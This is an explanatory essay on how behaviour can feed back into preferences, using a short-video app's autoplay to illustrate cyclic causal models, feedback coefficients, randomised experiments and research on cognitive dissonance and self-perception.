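# Causal models of preferences, stated preferences and behaviour: why behaviour can change preferences

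## What are preferences, stated preferences and behaviour?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy, psychologists study how people form them, and companies and governments often try to satisfy them. Most of this work assumes that preferences come first and behaviour follows. Since the 1950s, psychologists have also gathered evidence that behaviour can change preferences, so that people come to want to do something partly because they have already done it. If this happens often, it is a problem for anyone who judges a product by how much people use it or by what they say they want from it, because using the product may have changed their preferences.

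Suppose Dana uses a short-video app that plays one clip after another until she stops it. Weighing everything she cares about, including her sleep, she would rather watch for half an hour in the evening than for two hours, and she would rather see cooking lessons than pranks. When a survey in the app asks what she would like more of, she ticks "documentaries", which sounds better than cooking lessons or pranks. The app's log for the week records two hours of watching a night, mostly pranks.

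Dana's ranking of the half-hour evening above the two-hour evening is her *preference*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation: it concerns value and not fact, it belongs to a particular person or group, and it sets one thing against another. It is also an overall evaluation, which takes in everything the person thinks relevant. Everyday speech allows a narrower use. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Jill has promised her husband to stay sober and so drinks water with dinner. One can say that Jill preferred the wine but kept her promise, or that, given the promise, she preferred the water. As the word works here, Jill preferred the water, because the promise is among the things she weighs. (Hausman's own label for this is "total" preference.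 He keeps "overall" for the narrower kind, which invites confusion.)

Dana's tick in the survey is a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want or like when asked. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person does. An observer who had only the log would infer that Dana likes pranks and wants a lot of them. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* opens with a similar mismatch, a self-declared lover of classical music whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Stafford argues that what people do always depends on what their circumstances allow, so behaviour can mislead an observer too. He borrows a story from the writer Tom Slee about two friends walking in remote country. One falls down a well, and the other offers to throw down a rope for $1,000,000. The friend in the well will pay, and does in a sense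 prefer paying to dying, but nobody would take the payment as a guide to what that person wants from a friend.

The *choice setting* is the options, defaults, prices and prompts that a person faces when acting. Dana's includes autoplay, which continues unless she acts to stop it. *User welfare* is how well her life goes as a result of using the app. Neither hours of use nor satisfaction is enough to determine it. The economics paper *How are preferences revealed?* separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists five things that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. At least two of these apply to Dana's evening, since autoplay makes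 her choice passive and the tiredness comes tomorrow. Even a clear-headed person can prefer something that lowers their own welfare, such as suffering a harm in another person's place.

### Arrows, hidden variables and interventions

The claim that behaviour changes preferences is causal, and causal claims are easier to state with a diagram. An arrow from X to Y means that if someone changed X and nothing else, Y would change too. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) requires this change to be "surgical", meaning that it sets the value of X and cuts X off from whatever would normally have determined it. The change need not be one that a person could actually make.

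Dana's preference is a *latent variable*, a quantity that no one can observe directly. An analyst has to infer it from things that can be observed, such as the ticks and viewing hours recorded in a database, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever.

Suppose the company notices that people who watch many cooking clips also give cooking high ratings. A liking for cooking could produce both the watching and the ratings, or the watching could have produced the liking. The data would look the same in either case, so collecting more of it would not help. To tell the two explanations apart, the company could intervene by picking users at random, filling their feeds with cooking clips for a month whatever their tastes, and then comparing their ratings with everybody else's. Because the users are picked at random, an earlier liking for cooking cannot explain a difference between the groups.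 Users can still skip clips, so the experiment influences what they watch but does not fully control it. Researchers cannot randomly assign the preference itself. They can inform people, persuade them or expose them to something, but each of these may also affect what people say or do through routes other than the preference.

### The one-way picture

The ordinary view of Dana, and of most consumers in economics textbooks, comes to this:

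stated preference ← preference → behaviour

Dana's preference causes both her survey answer and her viewing. Other things also affect them, such as autoplay and a wish to seem cultured, so her answer and her viewing log can disagree. In this model, neither her answer nor her viewing affects her preference. An experimenter who changed her viewing for a month and then restored the old feed would therefore find her preference unchanged.

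Until the late nineteenth century, economists largely agreed that people choose what they expect to bring the most pleasure, and they derived preferences from pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to drop utility and build the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. He needed one restriction, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference: a person who picks one bundle of goods over another does not, at the same time, pick the other over the first (quoted in Guala 2019, *Preferences*). Houthakker showed in 1950 that further restrictions on choices were enough to recover everything the preference-based theory implied about demand. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.

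Read literally, Samuelson's proposal does not support the one-way picture, because it includes no preferences for the arrows to start from. The picture belongs to a milder view, that choices are *evidence* of preferences, which Guala thinks has always existed alongside the radical one. The phrase "revealed preference", which Samuelson introduced only in 1948, fits the milder view better, because a choice can reveal a preference only if there is one.

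Economists mostly use these tools to estimate a utility function from the choices they have seen and predict choices from menus they have not seen. This requires the preference to stay the same. The weak axiom forbids contradictory choices at the same time, but economists observe choices over time. An analyst who pools a choice made on Monday with one made on Tuesday has to assume that the first did not change the preference behind the second.

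### Ariely and Norton's claim

Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences*, argue that this assumption is unsafe. They give the example of a person who pays more than usual for a bottle of wine because they want to make a toast. In the standard view, the extra value disappears once the toast is over, but Ariely and Norton think that some of it remains. In their account, a person does something because of a temporary feature of the situation that has no bearing on how good the option is. Later, the person remembers the action but overlooks the situation's influence, and concludes that they must have wanted the thing. When they next face a similar choice, they decide based on both that conclusion and the pleasure they actually expect. Ariely and Norton call this process "self-herding" because people follow their own past behaviour as they might follow a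 crowd. In this account, Dana watches pranks on a tired evening because the app happened to queue them, and a week later she believes she is someone who likes pranks.

People can also change a preference by learning from experience. Someone who tries olives several times finds out how much they enjoy them, which is a good reason for the preference to change. Ariely and Norton describe a different process, in which the first action can supply an arbitrary starting value that people then treat as information about their own tastes.

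The studies cited for the claim that behaviour can change preferences support it unevenly. In one, participants said whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, and then bid for them. People with higher numbers bid more for wine, though they still bid more for better bottles. But the number may have influenced the bids directly, without participants inferring anything from their own behaviour. In another study, whether students enrolled at a college depended on the weather on the day they visited. This shows that circumstances can affect a choice, which is possible even if behaviour never changes preferences. Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment fits the claim best. They paid participants either a little or a lot to tell another person that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who were paid little said they liked the task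 more and were more eager to take part in a similar experiment. This suggests that their behaviour changed their preferences, but the experimenters recorded only what participants said they liked.

Ariely and Norton leave open whether paying more for a wine makes it more pleasant to drink or only distorts the drinker's estimate of the pleasure. They cite brain-imaging work in which higher price labels changed activity in regions that researchers associate with reward and memory, but not in taste regions. They take this as a hint that an undistorted taste may remain underneath. They also leave open whether the influence of past behaviour fades as people learn what they enjoy, or grows as memories of that behaviour accumulate.

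A preference is the evaluation that a person brings to a choice. A mistaken memory of enjoyment can raise that evaluation just as real enjoyment can, so behaviour can change preferences even when people misremember how much they enjoyed something. The difference matters a lot for welfare, since a drinker who overrates a wine pays more for it without enjoying it more.

### A pattern of choices or a state of mind?

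All of this assumes that preferences exist apart from behaviour, which some economists would deny. Beck says that "revealed preference theory" can mean a research programme for deriving utility functions from choices, a rule that economists should use only choice data as evidence, or the thesis that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. Beck calls this thesis behaviourism and treats it as a claim only about economists' technical vocabulary, so a behaviourist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine may well be describing something in her head.

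If behaviourists are right, "behaviour changes preferences" means only that choices at one time affect later choices. That may be true and worth knowing, but it isn't a claim about a person's mental state. If preferences are mental evaluations, as Hausman thinks, the phrase means that acting has changed a hidden mental state that will cause later actions.

The standard objection to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Guala's version, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed, while Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and believes that both are open. Both men eat at Bella Napoli, although their preferences are opposite. Another objection is that behaviourists cannot use preferences to explain anything. If preferring falafel just is choosing it, then saying that a diner chose falafel because she preferred it amounts to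 saying that she chose it because she chose it.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, add that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them, and physicists believe in electrons that they know only by their traces. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, the existence of whatever their best theories require. The best theories of economic decisions contain preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept those too. A determined behaviourist can reply that a utility function only summarises choices and was never meant as a theory of the mind. Dietrich and List make a stronger case with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple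 when the large one is gone. No single ranking of apples fits both choices. Politeness explains them, but so do several rival stories, and the choices alone cannot decide between these, though asking the guest might.

Johanna Thoma gives the most developed defence of the behavioural reading in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She concedes that economists must describe a person's options as the person believes them to be. Tony thought Vesuvio was closed, so he was not choosing between the two restaurants. Once beliefs are included in this way, she argues, preferences can still be understood in terms of choice behaviour. According to Beck, she also sees advantages in leaving out motives, because the theory then doesn't depend on any particular account of mental processes and applies to people who decide in quite different ways.

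Thoma also criticises the opposing view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, arguing that the preferences in decision theory cannot be the ones in people's heads. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To fit both days into one consistent ranking, a theorist has to rank coffee on a quiet day, tea before a meeting, and so on through every circumstance that could make a difference. People rarely form such rankings before they act.

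In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers the charge of empty explanation. She argues that it rests on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists ought to reject. She recommends the unificationist view, on which we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few patterns. On this view, a single utility function that fit a thousand of Dana's evenings would explain them, whether or not it represented a cause.

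Beck disagrees, and has the stronger argument on the main points. Thoma's method includes in the description of an option any feature whose perceived presence would change the choice. Beck points out that these are exactly the features the person's motives respond to, so the method reintroduces preferences under another name. Nor does a preference need to be a conscious thought. The coffee drinker's preference can be the whole mechanism, only partly open to introspection, that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. Someone who had watched her only on quiet days would conclude that she simply likes coffee, and would mispredict her choice on the day of a meeting. A company that has seen Dana only with autoplay on could similarly mispredict what Dana would do with it off.

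Another of Beck's arguments bears directly on Ariely and Norton, though he does not have them in view. Suppose that a hidden mechanism produces both a choice of coffee over tea and a choice between two lottery tickets, one for coffee and one for tea. Somebody now switches the woman's choice of drink by a trick, leaving the mechanism alone. If one choice directly causes the other, she should now pick the tea ticket. But the mechanism still favours the coffee ticket, so the behaviourist has two causes pulling against each other. Beck concludes that when economists speak of changing a preference they must mean changing the mechanism. The argument depends on the trick leaving the mechanism as it was. For two choices made close together that is reasonable. For choices weeks apart it is exactly what Ariely and Norton dispute. They would add an arrow from the first choice to the mechanism, and let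 the mechanism alter the second:

behaviour now → preference → behaviour later

A behaviourist would explain behaviour without referring to preferences. Choice data from one unchanging setting may never show whether this is right, but ratings, the reasons people give, and choices in unfamiliar settings might.

Guala takes a position between the camps. He thinks a preference is a disposition, meaning that in circumstances C, something about the agent leads to behaviour B, and economists need not say what that something is. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza. He refuses the next one on a gut feeling, the one after that because he remembers the illness, and a third out of habit. Guala counts this as one preference with three different causes. The cause need not be mental, since hiring committees and hermit crabs also have preferences. When electric shocks drive hermit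 crabs out of their shells, they are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Erik Angner thinks economists treat preference as a primitive term and need no definition of it. He also doubts that anyone does the enormous amount of weighing that Hausman's definition seems to require. Hausman replies that calling a preference an evaluation implies nothing about how a person arrived at it, so it may rest on a whim.

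If Dana opens the app each night purely out of habit, the habit can count as part of her preference under Guala's proposal. If a preference is instead an evaluation, the habit is a separate cause of her behaviour, and she can open the app every night while ranking it below a book.

### The mental reading, and what survives without it

From here on, "preference" means the evaluation, a mental state that helps to cause choice but is not its only cause. This is looser than Hausman's notion, under which a person with true beliefs always chooses what they most prefer. It allows for habit and autoplay keeping Dana watching past the half-hour she wanted. The definition is useful because people compare what users say with what users do in the hope that both are evidence of what users want. For a strict behaviourist, a survey answer is just more behaviour, with no underlying preference for it to report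 correctly or incorrectly. The drawback is that nobody can observe preferences in this sense, so every finding that a preference has changed includes an inference that could be wrong.

Someone who rejects the mental reading can still accept that earlier behaviour has affected later behaviour if experimenters assign behaviour at random and people afterwards choose differently. They can also accept that, if watching pranks leads to more watching of pranks, the company cannot treat this month's log as a record of what Dana wanted before she installed the app. But the behaviourist cannot ask whether Dana now thinks more highly of pranks or has only got used to opening the app. Guala can ask that question, but he would call both of them changes in her preference.

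## How can preferences cause behaviour while behaviour causes preferences?

Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong published a causal graph in 2022 in which preference and behaviour cause each other. The graph also includes capability and choice architecture. Capability means a person's physical and psychological skills, including memory and willpower. Choice architecture means the physical and social surroundings in which a person acts. Nine arrows connect the four variables.

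| Arrow | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| preference → behaviour | People tend to do what they prefer |
| behaviour → preference | People often act first and form a new preference as a result |
| capability → behaviour | People avoid what they find physically or mentally difficult |
| behaviour → capability | Practice builds skill |
| choice setting → behaviour | Defaults, prompts and similar features change what people do |
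| behaviour → choice setting | People alter their surroundings by acting in them |
| choice setting → capability | Some environments teach people more than others |
| choice setting → preference | Surroundings influence what people want |
| capability → preference | On average, people prefer activities they find easy |

Some of this comes from COM-B, a model of behaviour change by Michie and colleagues in which capability, opportunity and motivation produce behaviour. In COM-B, behaviour already affects all three in turn, as explained in *Institutional roles, structures, funding and research partnerships towards evidence-informed policy-making*, a survey of policy-makers in Nigeria that uses the model.

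The evidence for the arrows is uneven. Franklin and colleagues cite research on how people avoid mentally demanding tasks to support the claim that people avoid difficult things. They cite four works for the arrow from behaviour to preference, including Ariely and Norton's article and a 2019 paper by Hill, Kusev and van Schaik on how people's occupations influence their choices under risk. A link between occupation and risk-taking alone would not establish the arrow, because people who like risk may pick risky jobs. Franklin and colleagues cite nothing for the arrow from behaviour to choice setting, but it is easy to believe, since the app can queue more pranks when Dana watches one.

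The arrow from choice setting to preference rests partly on a definition. Franklin and colleagues count every state of wanting as a preference, including automatic urges, and hold that a person's surroundings influence such states by definition. If autoplay gives Dana an urge to let the next clip run, it has changed her preference in their sense. In the narrower sense used here, it has changed her preference only if she now ranks the longer evening higher, and showing that she does requires evidence.

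Their account includes other people's stated preferences, as part of a person's social surroundings, but not the person's own. Adding these requires a fifth variable, with an arrow from preference. It also needs an arrow from the choice setting, because the wording of a question influences the answer, and possibly one from behaviour, since Dana may answer by recalling what she watched last week. At least one arrow also runs from the new variable to the choice setting, because the app may queue documentaries when Dana ticks "documentaries".

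An analyst can see only some of these five variables.

| Variable | Status | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Latent | Nobody can see how she ranks a short evening against a long one |
| Stated preference | Observed | The app stores her tick, though not her reasons for it |
| Behaviour | Partly observed | The log shows how long clips played, but not whether she was looking or what she did on other apps |
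| Choice setting | Partly observed | The company knows its own defaults and prompts, but not who else was in the room |
| Capability | Partly observed | A test can measure her memory, while her willpower has to be inferred |

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) divides its variables in much the same way. In its model, a user sees a prompt and two responses from a language model, assigns each response a reward that nobody can observe, and picks one. The analyst observes the prompt, the responses and the pick, but not what the same user would have picked from a different pair. Similarly, Dana's company can observe what she did last month either with autoplay or without it, but not both.

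### Why a loop causes trouble

Most causal graphs are acyclic, so no path along the arrows leads back to its start. An analyst can then work out the variables' values in order, causes before effects, and get exactly one answer. If preference and behaviour cause each other, the analyst has no obvious place to start.

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, give a simple example of how equations that form a cycle can have many solutions or none. In the case of the app, let P be the hours a week that a person wants to spend on it and B the hours they do spend. If B = P and P = B, five hours for both fits the equations, and so does fifty. If instead B = P and P = B + 1, no values fit, because the person would always watch as much as they want and always want an hour more than they watch.

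Loops also undermine a common way of checking causal graphs against data. In a graph without loops, the arrows imply that some variables will be statistically unrelated once the analyst holds certain others constant. Bongers and colleagues note that the usual rule for finding these variables can fail when a graph has loops, although a weaker rule works for a large class of models. Regression has a related difficulty because the analyst must choose one variable as the response and the other as the predictor. Walmsley, Arif and Whitehead (2025) warn in *Towards a causal understanding of bidirectional effects in ecology and evolution* that ignoring feedback can bias the result.

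One remedy is to give each variable a date. Dana's preference this week influences what she watches this week, which influences her preference next week:

P(week 1) → B(week 1) → P(week 2) → B(week 2) → …

This graph has no loop. Bongers and colleagues point out that the processes behind real feedback are acyclic in this way, and cycles appear when a model approximates a process over time or describes only its equilibrium. For example, the price of a good depends on how much people supply and demand, and both depend on the price, but the adjustments happen one after another.

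This works only if the time step is short enough. If Dana's preference shifts from week to week and the analyst has only monthly totals, her preference and viewing will still have influenced each other within each month. Walmsley and colleagues describe models with fixed lags and also continuous-time models, which do not divide time into steps.

### Omar and autoplay

Omar uses the same app as Dana. Let P be the number of hours he would most like to spend on it in a week, B the number he does spend, and C the extra hours that autoplay adds. Suppose that

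B(t) = P(t) + C

P(t+1) = 0.7P(t) + 0.2B(t) + 0.5

where t is the week. The numbers are made up, but the second equation has a natural reading. Next week's preference is a weighted average of this week's preference (weight 0.7), this week's viewing (weight 0.2) and a permanent baseline of five hours (weight 0.1, which gives the 0.5). The 0.2 is the feedback coefficient, the strength of the arrow from behaviour to preference.

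*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) uses a similar rule for people who see the output of a generative model. Each person's preference moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average output, with no baseline pulling it back. In a variant, each person moves towards a single output they happen to see, but their expected preference still follows the first rule. Omar's equations can likewise describe his average path even if individual weeks are erratic.

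With autoplay off, Omar wants five hours and watches five each week. Then the company turns autoplay on (C = 1). In the first week he still wants five hours but watches six. The next week he wants 3.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 5.2 hours and watches 6.2, and the week after that he wants 5.38. Each week, the number of hours he wants moves a tenth of the remaining way to 7. He wants about 6.3 hours after ten weeks, and eventually settles at wanting 7 and watching 8.

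Autoplay has therefore added three hours to Omar's week, one directly and two by changing what he wants. If the company turns it off, his viewing drops at once from 8 to 7 hours, then keeps falling as his preference weakens, to 6.8 the next week and about 5.7 after ten weeks. Anyone who measured the effect only in the first week would find just one of the three hours.

Setting the feedback coefficient to zero alone would leave Omar wanting about 1.7 hours, with or without autoplay. The comparison is fairer if the lost weight moves to the baseline, which raises the constant to 1.5 and keeps his starting preference at five hours. Autoplay then raises his viewing to six hours but leaves his preference at five. When autoplay is removed, his viewing returns to five hours in the same week.

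Stronger feedback makes the loop unstable. If the coefficient is 0.3, Omar wants half an hour more every week even with autoplay off. If it is 0.4, each increase is larger than the last, and he goes from 5 hours to 6, then 7.1, then 8.31. A week has only 168 hours, so the feedback would have to weaken at some point. Once the feedback depends on how much a person already watches, viewing can settle at any of several levels, such as a low one and a high one. A month of autoplay could then move someone permanently from the low level to the high one, which cannot happen in Omar's original model.

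### Solving for the resting point

The other remedy keeps the loop and asks where it comes to rest. At rest, next week's preference equals this week's, so the dates can go:

B = P + C

P = 0.7P + 0.2B + 0.5

Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = 5 + 2C and B = 5 + 3C. When C = 1, P is 7 hours and B is 8 hours, as before. A cyclic structural causal model is made up of equations like these, which an analyst solves together.

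*Causal Structure Learning* (2017) requires the equations in linear models of this kind to have exactly one solution, and the system to converge to it. If the model is also to predict the effects of interventions, the system must still have a stable resting point after an intervention, which requires the product of the effects around every loop to be below one. Collecting the P terms in Omar's second equation gives P = (2/3)B + 5/3. An extra hour of P adds an hour to B, and an extra hour of B adds two-thirds of an hour to P, so the product is 2/3, which is below one.

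With a feedback coefficient of 0.3, the product is exactly one. The equations become B = P and P = B + 5/3, which have no solution for the same reason as the pair above. With a coefficient of 0.4, there is a solution again, but it is minus five hours of watching a week, which is impossible, and Omar's preference is moving away from that value anyway. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) distinguishes between equations having a unique solution and a system being able to reach it, which is a stronger condition.

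The resting equations also leave out how quickly people change. Suppose another user, Lena, follows the rule P(t+1) = 0.4P(t) + 0.4B(t) + 1. At rest, her equations are the same as Omar's, so she also wants five hours without autoplay and seven with it. But her preference rises by 0.4 hours after the first week of autoplay, twice as much as his. An analyst who saw them only at rest could not tell that her weekly feedback was stronger, or work out from the effects between P and B alone whether the loop was stable. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (2012) calls a system stable if the effects of a one-time disturbance die out, and explains that judging stability requires an assumption about how each variable depends on its own past.

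The analyst predicts the effect of a rule or a limit by replacing one of the equations. If Omar's phone stops him after three hours a week, B = 3 replaces B = P + C. His preference then settles at about 3.7 hours, lower than before but still more than he gets.

Bongers and colleagues show that such a replacement can leave a model with no solution even if it had one before. Imagine someone whose appetite for the app falls when she watches a lot and builds up when she doesn't, so that P(t+1) = P(t) − 0.2B(t) + 1, and who always watches as much as she wants. Her viewing settles at five hours. If she is limited to three, she wants 0.4 hours more every week without end, so the model has no solution. Omar's model doesn't have this problem because his preference equation has a single solution for any fixed amount of viewing. Bongers and colleagues call a model "simple" if every subset of its equations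 has exactly one solution, given the values of the other variables. Simple models may contain loops, but they give a single prediction for each intervention.

The dated version is safer in Omar's case. Ten weeks after the company turns autoplay on, his preference is still 0.7 hours short of its resting point. An analyst who assumed it had already settled would misjudge both where it would end up and how strongly autoplay had affected him.

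### What a correlation leaves open

If the company could read P directly, it might find three users who want to watch 5, 7 and 9 hours a week and who do watch 5, 7 and 9 hours. This correlation is perfect, but it might come entirely from differences in the users' baselines, with no feedback from behaviour to preferences.

Suppose three users follow Omar's rule, and autoplay adds zero, one and two hours to their viewing. Once their preferences and viewing stop changing, they want 5, 7 and 9 hours and watch 5, 8 and 11. The correlation between hours wanted and hours watched is perfect again, but this time behaviour has changed two of the preferences. The same correlation can therefore occur whether or not behaviour affects preferences.

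The slope of a line through the second set of points is misleading too. Along the line, viewing rises by 1.5 hours for every extra hour of preference, but in the model an extra hour of preference adds only one hour of viewing. The other half hour appears because autoplay raised both preference and viewing. Similarly, preference rises along the line by two-thirds of an hour for each extra hour of viewing, but the feedback coefficient is 0.2, meaning that an extra hour of viewing adds only 0.2 hours of preference.

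Following people over time is not enough to solve this. If autoplay adds the same hour every week, Omar's viewing is always his preference plus one, so the equation P(t+1) = 0.9P(t) + 0.7, which has no feedback, predicts his preference exactly as well as the true equation. Putting dates on the variables makes the two arrows easy to define, but measuring them requires something that changes viewing separately from preference. A rainy weekend or a broken phone might change his viewing this way, or the company can change it deliberately.

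### Randomising autoplay

Suppose many thousands of users have so far had autoplay off. The company tosses a coin for each user and turns autoplay on for a week for those who get heads. On average, the two groups wanted the same amount of viewing beforehand. If every user follows Omar's rule but with their own baseline, the autoplay group watches an hour more than the other group that week and wants 0.2 hours (12 minutes) more the week after. Dividing 0.2 by 1 gives a feedback coefficient of 0.2.

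Autoplay is an *instrumental variable* here. An instrumental variable changes a supposed cause, is unrelated to the other influences on the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Walmsley and colleagues also suggest using instrumental variables to separate two-way effects in data from a single point in time. In Omar's equations, C meets the last condition because it appears in the equation for viewing but not in the one for preference.

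The company cannot observe P directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far an AI system may shift people's preferences, suggests comparing what people do in the same fixed setting. The company could turn autoplay off for everyone in the second week. In the model, people then watch exactly as much as they want, so a 12-minute difference in viewing would be a 12-minute difference in preference. In reality, the extra viewing might also come from habit, with no change in how people rank ways to spend their evenings.

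The estimated effect of watching on wanting depends on how long the experiment lasts. If autoplay stays on for one group until everyone's preferences and viewing stop changing, that group ends up wanting two hours more and watching three hours more, a ratio of 2/3. This is the effect of an extra hour every week, while 0.2 is the effect of an extra hour in one week. Either figure would be hard to interpret without the duration.

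The company also can't use the coin toss to estimate how strongly preferences affect behaviour. It would need an instrumental variable that affects people's viewing only by changing their preferences, but informing or persuading people can also affect their viewing directly.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested autoplay with 76 Netflix users in the United States and found that disabling it significantly reduced key measures of viewing. Its lead author, Brennan Schaffner, argues that the five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to think about why they opened Netflix, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*. The participants described themselves as moderate to heavy users, so the effect on light users could differ.

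The result is good evidence for the arrow from choice setting to behaviour. It doesn't show whether there is a feedback arrow from behaviour to preference, because Omar's viewing falls when autoplay is removed whether or not his preference has changed. To test for feedback, researchers would have to put everyone back in the same setting and check whether a difference remained. They would also need far more people, because normal variation in the viewing of 76 people would probably hide a difference of 12 minutes a week.

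### When autoplay does more than add hours

The method assumes that autoplay affects preference only through the hours people watch, but Franklin and colleagues' graph includes a direct arrow from choice setting to preference and another path through capability.

Autoplay could easily have a direct effect on preferences. A user may conclude from the default that most people enjoy watching several clips in a row. Autoplay can also influence people through what it shows them. Omar might stop the next clip before it starts but notice from the preview that it belongs to a series on boat-building, and want more time on the app next week to watch it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* models influence of this sort, with preferences that move towards whatever output people see. Or the countdown might annoy Omar and put him off the app.

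Suppose the previews add 0.1 hours to next week's preference, however much a person watches. The company would measure an effect of 0.3 and overstate the feedback by half. If there were no feedback and the previews added 0.2, the results of the one-week experiment would be the same as if everyone followed Omar's rule. If the previews instead annoyed people and lowered the preference by 0.2 hours, this would cancel the real feedback and the company would measure no effect. Randomising more users would not fix these errors, because the coin toss assigns the previews and the annoyance together with the extra hours.

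Measuring behaviour in hours has another problem. An hour of clips picked by the app may affect Omar differently from an hour he picked himself. If autoplay changes what he watches as well as how much, the experiment measures the effect of watching the kind of clips autoplay picks, and other clips may have a different effect.

Other paths are harmless because they run through behaviour. If watching more clips makes Omar better at finding good ones, and he therefore wants to watch more, that is an effect of his behaviour and belongs in the estimate. The same is true if the app uses his extra viewing to choose better clips for him, although the coefficient then describes Omar and the app together. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the related point that because a recommender system's predictions and its users' preferences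 change each other, it is hard to tell whether the system is learning what people prefer or steering them.

The company can make direct effects less likely by changing less at once. It could show both groups the same preview and countdown, and vary only whether the next clip starts by itself. It could also change how much people watch in another way, such as a random discount for subscribers who pay by the hour, and see whether the estimate stays near 0.2. If it does, a direct effect of autoplay becomes less plausible, because the discount would need a direct effect of matching size to produce the same estimate. But a discount may have a direct effect too, for example if people infer from it that the app was not worth the full price.

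## By what mechanisms could behaviour change preferences?

The company could learn from an estimate of the feedback coefficient how much an hour of viewing changes what Omar wants, but not why, which matters for predicting the effect of autoplay. If people come to like clips because they chose them, autoplay should change their preferences little, because it chooses for them. If seeing a clip is enough to make people like it, autoplay could change their preferences a lot. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms, some of which would make people want more of what they have been doing, and others less.

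### Making opinions fit actions

In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two things they know do not fit together, and that they try to get rid of it. Someone who has acted against their own opinion cannot undo the act, but can reduce the discomfort by changing the opinion. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) applies this idea to a person who has said the opposite of what they believe. The statement clashes with the belief, but it fits with any reason the person had for making it, such as a payment or a threat. If D is the sum of everything that clashes and C the sum of everything that fits, the total dissonance depends on D/(D + C). A larger payment raises C and lowers the dissonance, so opinions should change most when the payment was barely enough to get the person to speak.

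In their experiment, male students at Stanford spent an hour on boring tasks, putting spools on a tray and giving pegs quarter turns. Some then received $1 for telling the next participant that the tasks had been fun, and others received $20. Later, an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group, and −0.45 among students who had told nobody anything. If people came to like whatever earned them money, the $20 group should have given the highest ratings.

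The experimenters dropped 11 students, leaving only 20 in each group. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, and two of those seven had told the next participant that the experiment was boring. Students who did this were probably the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 group's average.

Later researchers mostly varied freedom instead of payment, reasoning that people who have no choice already have an excuse for what they did. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) reports the largest test of this kind, which recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. Experimenters reminded one group that they could refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to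 refuse, wrote about other policies. Support for the unpopular policy rose by 1.00 points among those reminded they could refuse, 0.97 among those told to begin, and 0.47 in the third group. The reminder made students feel freer but made no difference to their opinions.

This counts against versions of the theory in which free choice is essential. It doesn't count against Festinger's original version, which needs only an inconsistency, but the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024), a reply to commentaries on the replication, also criticised the small samples in much of the earlier research.

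### Inferring tastes from actions

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains Festinger and Carlsmith's result without appealing to discomfort. In this theory, people learn about their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. When their inner sense of what they like is weak or ambiguous, they are in the same position as an outside observer. An observer who hears a student praise a dull task for $20 will attribute the praise to the money. If the student got only $1, the observer will conclude that he enjoyed the task, and Bem thought the student would draw the same conclusion about himself. Ariely and Norton's "self-herding" is a later version of this idea.

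Behaviour should therefore affect preferences most when people have little idea what they like. Dana knows that she enjoys cooking clips, so skipping them for a week should not change her mind. But if she spends an evening watching clips about beekeeping, which she has never thought about, she may decide that it interests her. Evidence that firm tastes shift as easily as vague ones would count against the theory.

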